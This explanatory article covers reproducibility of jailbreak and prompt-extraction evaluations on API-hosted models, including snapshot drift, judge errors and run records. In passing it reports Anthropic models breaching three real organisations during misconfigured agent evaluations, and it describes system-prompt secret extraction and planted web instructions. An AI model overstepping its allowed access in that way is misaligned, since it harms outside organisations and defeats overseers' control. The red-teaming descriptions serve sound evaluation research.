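# Reproducibility of security evaluations of API-hosted language models

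## What a security evaluation produces and what it means to reproduce it

A security evaluation of a language model tests how well the model resists an adversary who wants it to give dangerous instructions, leak confidential text or break its developer's rules. Researchers send the model a set of hostile requests and count how many succeed. They usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful under a stated rule. People cite these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack works better than an older one.

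Many of the most capable models are API-hosted, meaning that researchers can send them requests through a provider's application programming interface (API) but can't get the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so a second team can test the same model as the first. With an API-hosted model, the second team can test only what the provider is serving at the time, which limits how much of the original evaluation it can check.

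### From test prompts to a published rate

In this invented example, a team collects 200 test prompts, each asking for something a model should refuse. It sends each prompt five times to an API-hosted model and five times to an open-weight model running on the team's own computer, for a total of 1,000 responses per model. A judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack, marks 120 of the API-hosted model's responses as successes. The team publishes an attack success rate of 12.0% for that model.

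An evaluation starts from its source data, which consists of the prompts, any reference answers, and any attack prompts the team builds from the plain requests. The researchers control all of it. Two hundred prompts is an ordinary size. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range at 100 to 500 and found evaluations that used as few as 40. Many papers say little or nothing about how the subset was chosen. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ten prompts that an earlier study had filed under forbidden political activities. By its reading, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were fine to answer, so a model that answered all ten would have clearly broken the policy only once.

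Each request carries a prompt and some settings. Where the API allows it, the team chooses the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word) and the maximum length of the answer. The provider controls everything behind the API, including the weights, the filters that screen requests and answers, and the date of every update. In *Whisper Leak*, a study of 28 hosted models, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) lost some of their harmless control questions because providers' content filters made the queries fail. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of OpenAI's models, reports dramatically different behaviour through the API and through the chat interface, although OpenAI presents the two as identical or nearly so. The 12.0% therefore describes the API and can't be taken as a figure for the chat app.

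A team that runs a model on its own computer controls the whole set-up, but this helps other people only if the team documents it. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, while varying small implementation details that a careful researcher could reasonably choose either way. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt.

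The harvested outputs from both models are 2,000 raw responses and the metadata returned with them, such as the model's identifier and the time. The team can always generate more responses from the open-weight model, but for the API-hosted model, these outputs may be the only surviving evidence of how the service behaved that week.

Everything the team computes from the outputs is a generated result, from the judge's 2,000 labels to the rates and tables in the paper. The researchers are back in control at this stage, and their choice of scoring procedure can greatly change the reported success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models under different scoring procedures. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when a program matched keywords and 2.7% when a language model applied written scoring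 instructions.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of a judge's mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The rate that the team should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the judge in the invented example recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures, a measured 12.0% corresponds to a true rate of about 8.2%. Judge errors can also distort comparisons, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. In a worked case from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%.

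The team also has to decide whether to count responses or prompts. The 12.0% is a rate per response. The team could instead count a prompt as broken if any of its five responses succeeded. The 120 successes could come from as few as 24 prompts or as many as 120, so the per-prompt rate could be anywhere from 12% to 60%. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each of K independent tries, the per-prompt rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 47% for p = 0.12 and K = 5.

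Chouldechova and colleagues found this confusion in a published comparison of two methods. The method with a reported success rate of 89% needed only one success among 392 responses per prompt, while the method reported at 31% had a single response per prompt. The papers they reviewed often defined the rate ambiguously, and the accompanying code often left out the calculation. Readers can rarely resolve the ambiguity without a log of every response and label.

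### Why the standard definitions do not fit

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many computer science conferences, has standard definitions for this kind of checking. An artifact, in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, is a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, so the prompts, the code, the outputs and the labels all qualify. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) sets out the two terms that matter most:

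- **Reproducibility**: "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts". The group uses the same measurement procedure and measuring system, under the same operating conditions.
- **Replicability**: an independent group gets the same result with a different measuring system and "artifacts which they develop completely independently".

ACM swapped the two words in that 2020 revision, so papers that follow its older usage mean the reverse.

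Reproducibility works well enough for the open-weight half of the invented example, because a second team can download the same weights and rebuild the environment (the software, library versions, hardware and settings in which the experiment ran). If that team uses the 200 prompts and the original code to send the 1,000 requests to the API-hosted model again, this is not replication, because the team is using the original artifacts. The team cannot claim reproduction either, because it cannot establish that the operating conditions are the same.

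Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chasing Shadows* that vendors often update models or harden them against attack without changing the model's name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a different version over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A snapshot, a dated version whose identifier the provider promises not to change, is a better target, but a team repeating the evaluation still has to rely on that promise. OpenAI says that it makes no changes to a snapshot that affect the outputs, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance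 in Empirical Software Engineering* that nobody has yet shown how far this holds in practice.

When Angermeir and colleagues set out to repeat software engineering studies that used commercial models, they concluded that their work matched neither ACM term and decided to use the two interchangeably. That is reasonable for one paper, but it leaves the word "reproduced" with very little meaning.

Both ACM definitions require the same measurement "with stated precision", which is sensible when a model's output depends partly on chance. Even a single version can give different answers when a question is repeated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that puts the rate of such disagreement at 2.8% and 7.0%. Because identical text is the wrong test, a second team needs to know how close to 12.0% its result must be to count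 as the same. Most papers don't provide this information, since safety evaluations rarely report their uncertainty, as Beyer and colleagues complain.

### Recomputation, rerun and replication

It is clearer to name a check after what the second team actually does.

**Recomputation** means deriving the published results again from the saved outputs, without calling the model. The second team needs the harvested outputs, the judge's rule and labels, and the code that turns labels into rates. If the team gets 120 out of 1,000 again, the arithmetic is right and the published figure comes from those outputs. This check still works after the provider updates or retires the model. If the judge is also an API-hosted model, the saved labels are essential, because the judge may have changed since it produced them.

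Recomputation arguably satisfies the core of ACM's definition of reproducibility, which is getting the same result from the author's own artifacts, even though nobody has queried the model. But it can reproduce a wrong result exactly, because it doesn't check whether the outputs were genuine and typical of the service or whether the judge was accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested model judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on the kind of material that attacks produce, the judges did on average only slightly better than chance.

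**A rerun** means sending the same requests again with the original artifacts and collecting new outputs. The second team needs the full source data, every request setting, the code, the judge, and access to the model under the identifier the first team used. A matching rate would show that the weakness is present in the service now, and would make it unlikely that the first result was due to chance or made up. It would not show that the service had stayed the same between the two runs, since different versions can produce similar rates. It also would not show that the prompts and the judge are sound, because any faults in them would affect both runs. Reruns on commercial models often fail to match, and a mismatch has several possible causes.

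**Replication** means testing the same claim with independently made artifacts. It requires the least material, only a model to which the claim applies and a description of the attack, the conditions and the success rule that is precise enough for another team to build a fair test. That team writes its own prompts and code and chooses its own judge. If it also finds the model vulnerable, the finding does not depend on one team's choices.

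Replication will not confirm the 12.0% itself or show that the first team calculated it correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish describing a particular set of trials from making an inference about trials that nobody has run. Recomputation can settle a description, such as "The judge marked 120 of these 1,000 responses as successes", while replication is the best test of an inference, such as "This model is vulnerable to this kind of attack". A failed replication is hard to interpret because the two set-ups differ. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) partly attributes its failure to match published success rates to such differences.

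### When the provider repairs the weakness

Security work is a special case because publishing a weakness in a hosted model, or warning the provider before publication, may well lead the provider to fix it.

Some attacks are already mitigated when they are disclosed, so a rerun should fail from the first day. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) disclosed its attack only after working with the affected providers to put mitigations in place. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports weaknesses in services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as they stood in early July 2026. After the researchers reported the weaknesses to the providers, all of whom acknowledged receipt, even they could not repeat the attacks. Acknowledging receipt does not confirm a fault, but the timing fits a repair much better than a mistake by the researchers.

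Providers also make their models more resistant to attack in ordinary updates. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) applied one known attack to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 78.0% to 31.0%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%. Two teams using the same prompts, one in March and one in June, would have published very different but correct figures for GPT-4.

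Partial repairs make a rerun even harder to interpret. McDonald and Bar Or worked with providers on initial countermeasures to the weakness they had found, and tested three kinds of mitigation. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. A rerun against a partially repaired service would find a smaller effect than the paper reported, and to an outsider it would look as if the paper had exaggerated.

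If a second team reruns the hypothetical evaluation a year later and gets a rate near zero, the first team may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the provider may have fixed the weakness in response to its paper. The new rate isn't enough to tell which. Nor does the failed rerun support the first team, since a fabricated result would fail in the same way. Distinguishing the two cases requires dated outputs from before the repair, confirmation by outsiders while the weakness was still open, or a statement from the provider about what it changed and when. The first team can secure only the outputs without anyone's cooperation, and it has to save them at the time because nobody can collect them again after a repair.

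## Recording which model was tested and how it was called

Saved outputs are useful only if readers know which model produced them and under what conditions. With an API-hosted model, the team has to record this while the experiment runs, because much of it is impossible to recover later.

### How often papers leave the model unidentified

In a paper for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, Evertz and colleagues measured how often security researchers leave this information out. They searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences, manually reviewed more than 1,000 candidate papers, and kept the 72 in which a language model was essential to the method. Of these, 38 studied the security or safety of language models, and the other 34 used a model for a security task, such as finding vulnerabilities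 in code.

Two reviewers from a team of fifteen read each paper against written guidelines without seeing each other's verdicts. They then discussed their differences, and a group of ten settled the cases they could not resolve. The reviewers looked for nine pitfalls and marked one as present if it affected the whole paper. They had separate labels for pitfalls that affected only part of a paper, or that were likely but impossible to prove.

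| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers where it is present | Of those, papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data from the internet for tampering | 3 | 0 |
| Inaccurate labels | A model labels the data and nobody validates the labels | 8 | 5 |
| Data leakage | The training data may contain the test data | 15 | 7 |
| Model collapse | A model trains on text that other models generated | 10 | 0 |
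| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model, so part of it is lost | 14 | 6 |
| Prompt sensitivity | One fixed or vague prompt serves for every model | 13 | 3 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The paper extends findings to models it did not test | 14 | 3 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper does not identify the model precisely | 53 | 0 |

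Every paper had at least one pitfall, and model ambiguity was by far the most common. Evertz and colleagues found it in 53 papers (73.6%) and in parts of another nine, and none of those 62 papers discussed it. Researchers did discuss 60% of the cases of inaccurate labels, so they were not generally unwilling to admit weaknesses. Most of them probably didn't realise that the model name they gave was ambiguous.

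The 73.6% figure includes papers on open-weight models as well as API-hosted ones. For open-weight models, the missing detail may be the exact version of the downloaded files or the level of quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). All 72 papers predate 2025, so practice may have improved since.

### How much the version matters

Evertz and colleagues then tested whether the missing detail would have changed any results. They tested every snapshot of four OpenAI models that was available at the time. They put a secret key in each model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the answer. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, spread evenly over 16 types of attack, and varied the wording of the system prompt. The shutdown dates below come from an August 2026 version of OpenAI's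 *Deprecations*, except those in the last two rows, which come from a later version of the list.

| Snapshot | Attack success rate | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 4.63% | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 16.11% | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | 9.56% | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 8.05% | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 1.81% | 26 March or 23 October 2026 (OpenAI lists both) |
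| gpt-4-0125-preview | 2.13% | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 2.31% | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 1.01% | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 0.10% | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 0.20% | 14 January 2027 |

If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell whether it tested the snapshot that revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts or the newer one that revealed it in 16.11%. An update therefore does not always make a model harder to attack. With about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

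The other gaps are less convincing. GPT-4o's fall from 1.01% to 0.10%, or from about ten successes to one, is probably real, but the difference between 0.10% and 0.20% is a single success. Chance could also account for the differences within GPT-4 and within GPT-4 Turbo, although Evertz and colleagues call them notable. The experiment is good evidence that a change of snapshot can transform a result, but not that it usually does.

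The newest snapshot in the attack experiment dates from November 2024, so the results don't show how far two snapshots of a late-2026 model might differ. The more recent ChatGPT-5 comparison by Kirgis and colleagues also found a large change under a single model name, but it measured behaviour in long conversations, not resistance to attack. No one can repeat the original experiment in full, because OpenAI scheduled eight of the ten snapshots to shut down by 23 October 2026, and gpt-4-0314 went offline a month after the conference where Evertz and colleagues presented their results.

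In their second experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech. The original paper had named its model only as GPT-4, so they ran the method with three models that a reader might take that name to mean. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the method flags.

| Model that ran the method | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
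|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82.05% | 87.07% | 88.70% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41.03% | 95.52% | 77.16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 61.54% | 88.07% | 82.45% |

The later models appear to use a stricter definition of hate. For example, the oldest model classified a test tweet abusing an unvaccinated person as hate against a group, while GPT-4.1 classified it only as toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, since GPT-4.1 is a separate product with its own name, and Evertz and colleagues list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo in the attack experiment. Still, the original paper identified the model to readers only as "GPT-4".

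This matters for attack evaluations because many use a hosted model as the judge, and a judge is also a classifier. If the recall of a judge with few false positives fell from 82% to 41%, the measured attack success rate would roughly halve even though the tested model had not changed. A hosted judge therefore needs the same documentation as the model under test.

### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a poor choice for an experiment because the model it points to can change, though it is convenient for a company that always wants the newest model. Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable model. On the separate Gemini API, Google moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3-flash-preview on 21 January 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May. A paper that reports tests of gemini-flash-latest "in May 2026" could therefore describe either model or both.

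Google published the dates of those moves, but it can be hard to find out when an alias moved. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o began pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed the snapshot each alias pointed to, but not the date it started pointing there.

A snapshot is supposed to solve this. *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, another thread on the forum, quotes OpenAI as promising in 2023 to keep each snapshot stable. But OpenAI does not promise that one snapshot will behave like the next. According to *Backward compatibility*, a copy of its developer documentation, users should expect the same prompt to work differently on two snapshots of one model, and OpenAI doesn't count this as a breaking change. Replacing one GPT-4o snapshot with another is therefore a change of model,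 even if the provider presents it as routine maintenance.

Some models have no dated snapshot. In *Feature Request*, researchers asked OpenAI for one of gpt-5-chat-latest so that the model's behaviour would not change after they published their results. They were content for OpenAI to keep its instructions to the model secret, as long as those instructions stayed fixed. OpenAI shut the model down on 23 July 2026.

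Even a model name that contains a date can be redirected to a different model. When Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 in May 2025, it pointed the older name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to the new version. Seven weeks later it redirected both names to the stable gemini-2.5-pro. Anyone who kept sending requests to the March name would have tested three models in turn without changing their code. Conversely, many of Anthropic's current identifiers, such as claude-opus-5-5, contain no date. A team has to check the provider's documentation to learn whether a name is an alias or a snapshot, and should record the answer and the date it checked.

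### Retirement

Even a stable snapshot lasts only until the provider retires it. The three largest Western providers differ in how much warning they give. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may shorten these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models. Google's *Gemini deprecations* sets no minimum, but it lists the earliest date each model might be shut down, and Google promises to announce the exact date in advance.

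| Provider | Recent case | Notice given | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07, closing 11 December 2026 | Six months | They fail |
| OpenAI | Remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1, closing 14 January 2027 | Three months | They fail |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, retired 30 November 2026 | 61 days | They fail |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, retiring 22 January 2027 | 60 days | They fail |
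| Google | gemini-3-pro-preview, closed 9 March 2026 | 11 days | A newer model answers |

OpenAI's three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appears to be half of what its policy promises, since both models seem to be generally available. OpenAI gives no reason in its list. A research team should treat notice periods as intentions rather than guarantees. OpenAI says developers may sometimes be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but a team trying to reproduce an evaluation can't count on that.

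These periods are short compared with the time academic publishing takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for about 14 months, counting from the date in its identifier. If a team tested it in its first spring and submitted a paper that summer, Anthropic could have announced and completed the retirement while the paper was under review. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement. It has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date.

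For someone attempting a rerun, a failed request is much better than an answer from a different model, because the error shows that the original is gone. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, eight weeks after its general release, and began automatically routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. A team that reran an earlier evaluation of gemini-3.7-flash the next day would have received normal answers from the wrong model. Unless the team checked the release notes or any model name returned with the answers, it could easily have published the difference in results as a failure to reproduce.

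### Models that the public cannot call

Two teams can test different things under the same model name because providers don't give every customer the same service. Developers often let outside evaluators test a model before release. The developer may then train the model further before releasing it, or add filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Evaluators may also ask for the filters to be off, which is sensible when they want to know how the model would behave if the filters failed. But the resulting attack success rate is weak evidence of what ordinary customers could obtain, and they can't check it.

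Special access also continues after release. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Daybreak programme began offering two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to approved people who defend computer systems in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives them general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. OpenAI also recommends GPT-5.6 Sol to ordinary developers as a replacement for older models. If a paper reports only that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, readers can't know whether the requests went through Daybreak or an ordinary account, and the two may well differ in what they refuse. The tiers' identifiers, daybreak-blue-latest and daybreak-red-latest, look like aliases, so naming the tier alone would not identify the model.

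Restricted access still matters when a model is retired. OpenAI announced on 5 November 2026 that it would shut down gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, and it recommends "The most capable cyber model available to you" as a replacement. Two teams following this advice could test different models, depending on which ones OpenAI has approved each team to use. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice only for publicly released models. According to endoflife.date, a community site that tracks product retirements, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers.

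Access sometimes depends only on an account's history. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to users who had actively used them before. Google said that the models were not deprecated and that it would keep serving them until further notice. The original team could still rerun its evaluation, but an independent team with a new account could not.

### What the run record should contain

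A run record is a file that lists everything that stayed the same during the experiment. The team keeps it with the collected outputs, alongside a log that has one line for each call. Most fields take a few seconds to fill in.

The record starts with the provider, the endpoint (the address that receives the requests) and the API version. The API can change while the model stays the same. In 2026 Google changed the request and response format on one of its endpoints and removed the old format two weeks after the new one became the default, so older code would have stopped working. OpenAI planned to shut down one of its endpoints, the Assistants API, that August.

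The team should record the model identifier exactly as sent in the request and, separately, the identifier returned in the response, where the API provides one. The two can differ when a provider uses aliases or redirects requests. Some APIs also return a fingerprint, a short code for the configuration that served the request. A new fingerprint during an experiment indicates that something changed, but not what, and changes may also occur without altering the fingerprint. Statistical tests can sometimes detect unannounced changes without access to the provider's systems, but they are a weak substitute for the fingerprint.

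The team should record the date, time and time zone of each call. If the call used an alias, the time may be the only way to work out which model answered. Even with a snapshot, the time lets readers compare the run with the provider's announcements of updates, new filters and outages. The team should also note any retirement date the provider has published, because others can rerun the evaluation only until then. OpenAI now returns this date through its API for models that have one.

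Region and reseller matter because many customers reach a model through another company's cloud. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models. Microsoft's Azure does the same for OpenAI's models. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, gives 14 October 2026 as Azure's retirement date for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's own date. It also reports that Azure would start upgrading some GPT-4o deployments automatically in March 2026, three weeks before retiring them. A reseller may also apply its own filters.

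The team should record the full system prompt, or record that there was none. In the Llama test described earlier, omitting the system prompt alone sharply reduced an attack's success rate. The team should keep the text in its own files. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its platform, but later scheduled that feature and its hosted evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026. A team that kept its prompts or results only there would lose them.

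The team should record the values it used for temperature and the other sampling settings, and note which it sent explicitly and which were defaults, since defaults can change. Some services are phasing out these settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings in the API version of 21 October 2026, which rejects any request that includes them, and Google deprecated the same three in July. Teams can no longer count on being able to set the temperature to zero to make answers more repeatable. A second team repeating a 2025 study on a newer Claude model can't copy the study's temperature setting, even if the paper reports it.

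The limit on response length can change the attack success rate. If it cuts off a response before the harmful part, the judge will probably count the attack as a failure. The record should give the limit and the number of responses that reached it. Input limits matter too. Evertz and colleagues found that 24 of the 72 papers used, or probably used, inputs that were too long for the model in at least part of their work.

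Many current models reason before they answer, and the caller can often choose how much. This setting can matter as much as the model's name. OpenAI used to sell gpt-5-pro as a separate model, but it now recommends using gpt-6.1-sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro" instead. The model identifier therefore no longer shows whether a test used the pro version, and a paper could easily leave out the setting that does.

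If the model can use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, the record should list them with their exact definitions. Tools give attackers more ways to attack the model. For example, an attacker can plant hostile instructions in a web page that the model will read. Some tools are supplied by the provider and change with the model. When Google replaced its Antigravity agent in September 2026, it renamed most of the built-in tools, and the new agent edited selected lines instead of rewriting whole files. The earlier version was due to shut down 18 days later.

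For safety filters, the team should record every setting it could control, whether it changed any of them, and how often a filter visibly intervened. It also has to decide how to count blocked requests. In an evaluation of the whole service, it makes sense to count a block as a failed attack, because the filter protected the customer. In an evaluation of the model alone, a blocked request provides no evidence about whether the attack would have worked.

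Finally, the record needs to include the access tier, which covers the type of account, any special programme or approval, whether the model was a pre-release version, and whether the provider switched anything off for the team. A team that can't give details because of a confidentiality agreement can still say that its access was not public.

The record for the API-hosted model in the invented evaluation of 200 prompts, sent five times each, might look like this. The provider and all values are made up.

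| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provider, endpoint, API version | Example AI, chat endpoint, version 2026-04-01 |
| Model requested | example-large-2026-03-10, a snapshot according to the provider's documentation on 4 May 2026 |
| Model named in responses | example-large-2026-03-10 in all 1,000 |
| Fingerprint | Code A in 640 responses; code B in 360, from 14:10 UTC on 5 May |
| Dates and times | 4 May 2026, 09:12 UTC, to 6 May 2026, 17:40 UTC; exact time of each call in the log |
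| Published retirement date | None on 4 May 2026 |
| Region and reseller | European endpoint, bought directly from the provider |
| System prompt | One sentence; full text saved with the outputs |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, sent explicitly; all others left at their defaults |
| Token limits | 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer; 31 answers reached the limit |
| Reasoning settings | Effort "low"; reasoning text not returned |
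| Tools | None |
| Safety filters | Provider's default, no settings available; 40 responses were block notices, counted as failed attacks |
| Access tier | Ordinary paid account, public model, no special approval |
| Errors and retries | 22 calls repeated after time-outs; no call repeated because of its content |

The last row is included because automatic retries can bias the result. If the code repeats a request whenever the answer is empty or looks like a refusal, the attack gets extra attempts that the published count does not include.

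With this record, a second team can recalculate the published 12.0% rate without the 40 blocked requests, which gives 120 out of 960, or 12.5%. It can also compare the results before and after the fingerprint changed on 5 May. Suppose that 78 of the first 640 responses were successes and 42 of the remaining 360. The rates would be 12.2% and 11.7%, so whatever changed probably made little difference to this test. If the rates had been 18% and 1%, the original evaluation would have tested two different services, and the average would not describe either of them.

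Evaluators won't be able to fill in some fields because the provider doesn't disclose the information. An entry such as "the API returns no fingerprint" lets a reader distinguish information that was unavailable outside the company from information the team forgot to record.

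## Keeping local and API experiments in separate environments

The two halves of the invented evaluation run on different software. The team's computer has to load the open-weight model onto a graphics processor (GPU) and generate every answer, but for the API-hosted model it only has to send text over the internet and save the replies. Papers that test both kinds of model often come with a separate software environment for each.

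### Why one environment is rarely enough

Running a model locally requires several layers of compatible software. The GPU needs a driver, and the driver supports only certain versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. The numerical library has to match the CUDA version, and the library that loads the model has to be recent enough to support it. Calling an API usually requires only the provider's client library and a few general packages for sending web requests and checking data.

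The two sets can conflict because they share some of those general packages, and a Python environment normally holds only one version of each. If the model library needs version 1 of a package and the provider's client needs version 2, one of them won't work.

Separate environments are worth the trouble even when all the packages install together. The local environment should stay exactly as it was on the day of the experiment, since a library update could change the model's answers, but the API environment has to change whenever the provider changes its request format. If the two share packages, an update that keeps the API experiments working can alter or break the local ones.

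*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 640 papers for "reproducibility smells", signs that other people will struggle to repeat the work. One category covers problems with the environment, such as an artifact with no list of packages or an unstated Python or CUDA version.

The public artifact of "Chasing Shadows", the study of pitfalls in security research by Evertz and colleagues, has a separate directory for each of its six experiments, with a list of Python packages and a Dockerfile. A Dockerfile contains the instructions for building a container, which bundles a program with the system libraries it needs. Four experiments run on an ordinary desktop machine. The other two need GPUs and take four or five days to run in full, so the artifact includes smaller versions that show the code works but don't reproduce the published numbers.

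This layout groups code by experiment rather than by type of model, and two of the experiments call both local and hosted models. For these, the reader separately installs Ollama or LM Studio, programs that run open-weight models on a personal computer. This keeps the heavy GPU software out of the test script's environment. Ollama accepts requests in OpenAI's format, according to course notes from the University of Delaware, so the script can call a local model almost as if it were hosted. However, SitePoint, a site for web developers, warns that local and hosted calls return errors in different formats. This matters in a security evaluation because a blocked request may come back as an error.

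This arrangement falls short because a list of Python packages doesn't cover Ollama itself. The artifact appendix links to Ollama's download page without naming a version, so anyone who follows the link a year later will probably install a newer one.

The team in the invented evaluation could separate its files by the software they need:

| Directory | Contents | What it takes to use |
|---|---|---|
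| prompts | The 200 prompts, each with an identifier | Nothing |
| local | Code and environment for the open-weight model | A GPU |
| api | Code and environment for the API-hosted model | An API key |
| outputs | All 2,000 responses in one format | Nothing |
| judge | Code and environment for labelling responses | Depends on the judge |
| analysis | Code that turns labels into rates and tables | A laptop |
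| test | A few made-up responses with known labels | A laptop |

### Setting up the environments

The team should begin with a lock file for each environment. A lock file gives the exact version of every package, including dependencies, whereas an ordinary package list often names only the packages the researchers installed themselves, sometimes without versions. A container also fixes the system libraries, but the GPU driver belongs to the host machine, so the team has to record the driver and the GPU model separately. The team should also archive the finished container, because rebuilding it later from the recipe may download different software.

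The local environment record also needs the model's repository, commit hash (which identifies the exact version of the files) and quantization level. For tests of agents, models that can act through tools, it should include the network rules. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

The local code and the API code should save their outputs in the same format, with one record per attempt. Each record needs the prompt's identifier, the attempt number, the exact text sent, the raw answer and the reason the answer ended. It also needs a status from a fixed list, such as "answered", "blocked", "cut off" or "error". If the API code saves block notices as ordinary answers and the local code has no such category, a later analyst may not notice that the two sets of 1,000 responses contain different kinds of output.

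The judge should run in its own environment, where it reads the saved outputs and labels them. If it shares the local model's environment, an upgrade made for a new model could change the labels on old answers. A separate environment also lets a second team relabel everything without a GPU for the tested model or an account with its provider. It's sensible to hide the model's name from the judge and mix the local and API responses, especially if the judge is a person. A hosted judge needs its own run record, as described earlier.

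API keys should never go into the artifact, because anyone who finds one can spend the team's money and send requests in its name. The code can read each key from a setting on the user's machine, and the artifact can include a template with the values blank. A key deleted from the current files may still be in the version history, a saved notebook, a request log or an earlier container layer, so the team should search all of these before release and cancel the keys it used.

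Finally, the artifact should include a small test that runs without an API key. For example, a stand-in for the provider's server could return ten prepared replies, including a refusal, a block notice, an answer cut off halfway and a time-out. The judge and analysis code should then produce a known result, such as three successes among eight answered requests. If the judge is a hosted model, the test can use saved labels instead. Readers can use this test to check in a few minutes whether the code still works, even after the provider has retired the model, but not whether the published rate is right.

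Evertz and colleagues promise exactly matching numbers for only one of their six experiments. That experiment counts how many functions in published datasets are too long for a model to read in full. It takes about five minutes and involves no model generation. They warn that some results from the other five may vary slightly, on both local and hosted models.

### How the set-up can create a false difference

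Suppose the attack success rate in the invented evaluation is 12% for the API-hosted model and 20% for the local model. The hosted model may be safer, or the two environments may have processed the same prompts differently.

The chat template is easy to get wrong. A chat model is trained on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The provider of a hosted model adds these markers automatically, but a team running a model locally may have to choose the template that adds them. With the wrong markers, the model may not process the request as a user's message, and it can become either less likely to refuse or less able to give a useful answer. Formatting can also shift scores by up to 40% on tests of translating code between programming languages, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*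 (2025).

Some templates also insert a default system prompt if the researcher doesn't supply one. A team that leaves the field empty in both environments may therefore test with safety instructions in one and without them in the other. Researchers can detect this from input token counts. If the API reports 60 input tokens for a short request that the model's tokenizer splits into 15, the other 45 came from the template or a hidden prompt. This check works best for open-weight models, because the researcher has the tokenizer.

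When a conversation exceeds the input length limit, a local program may discard part of it without giving an error. In a test where the attacker tries to extract a secret from the system prompt, dropping the start of the conversation may remove the secret. The model then can't reveal it, and the evaluation records a successful defence.

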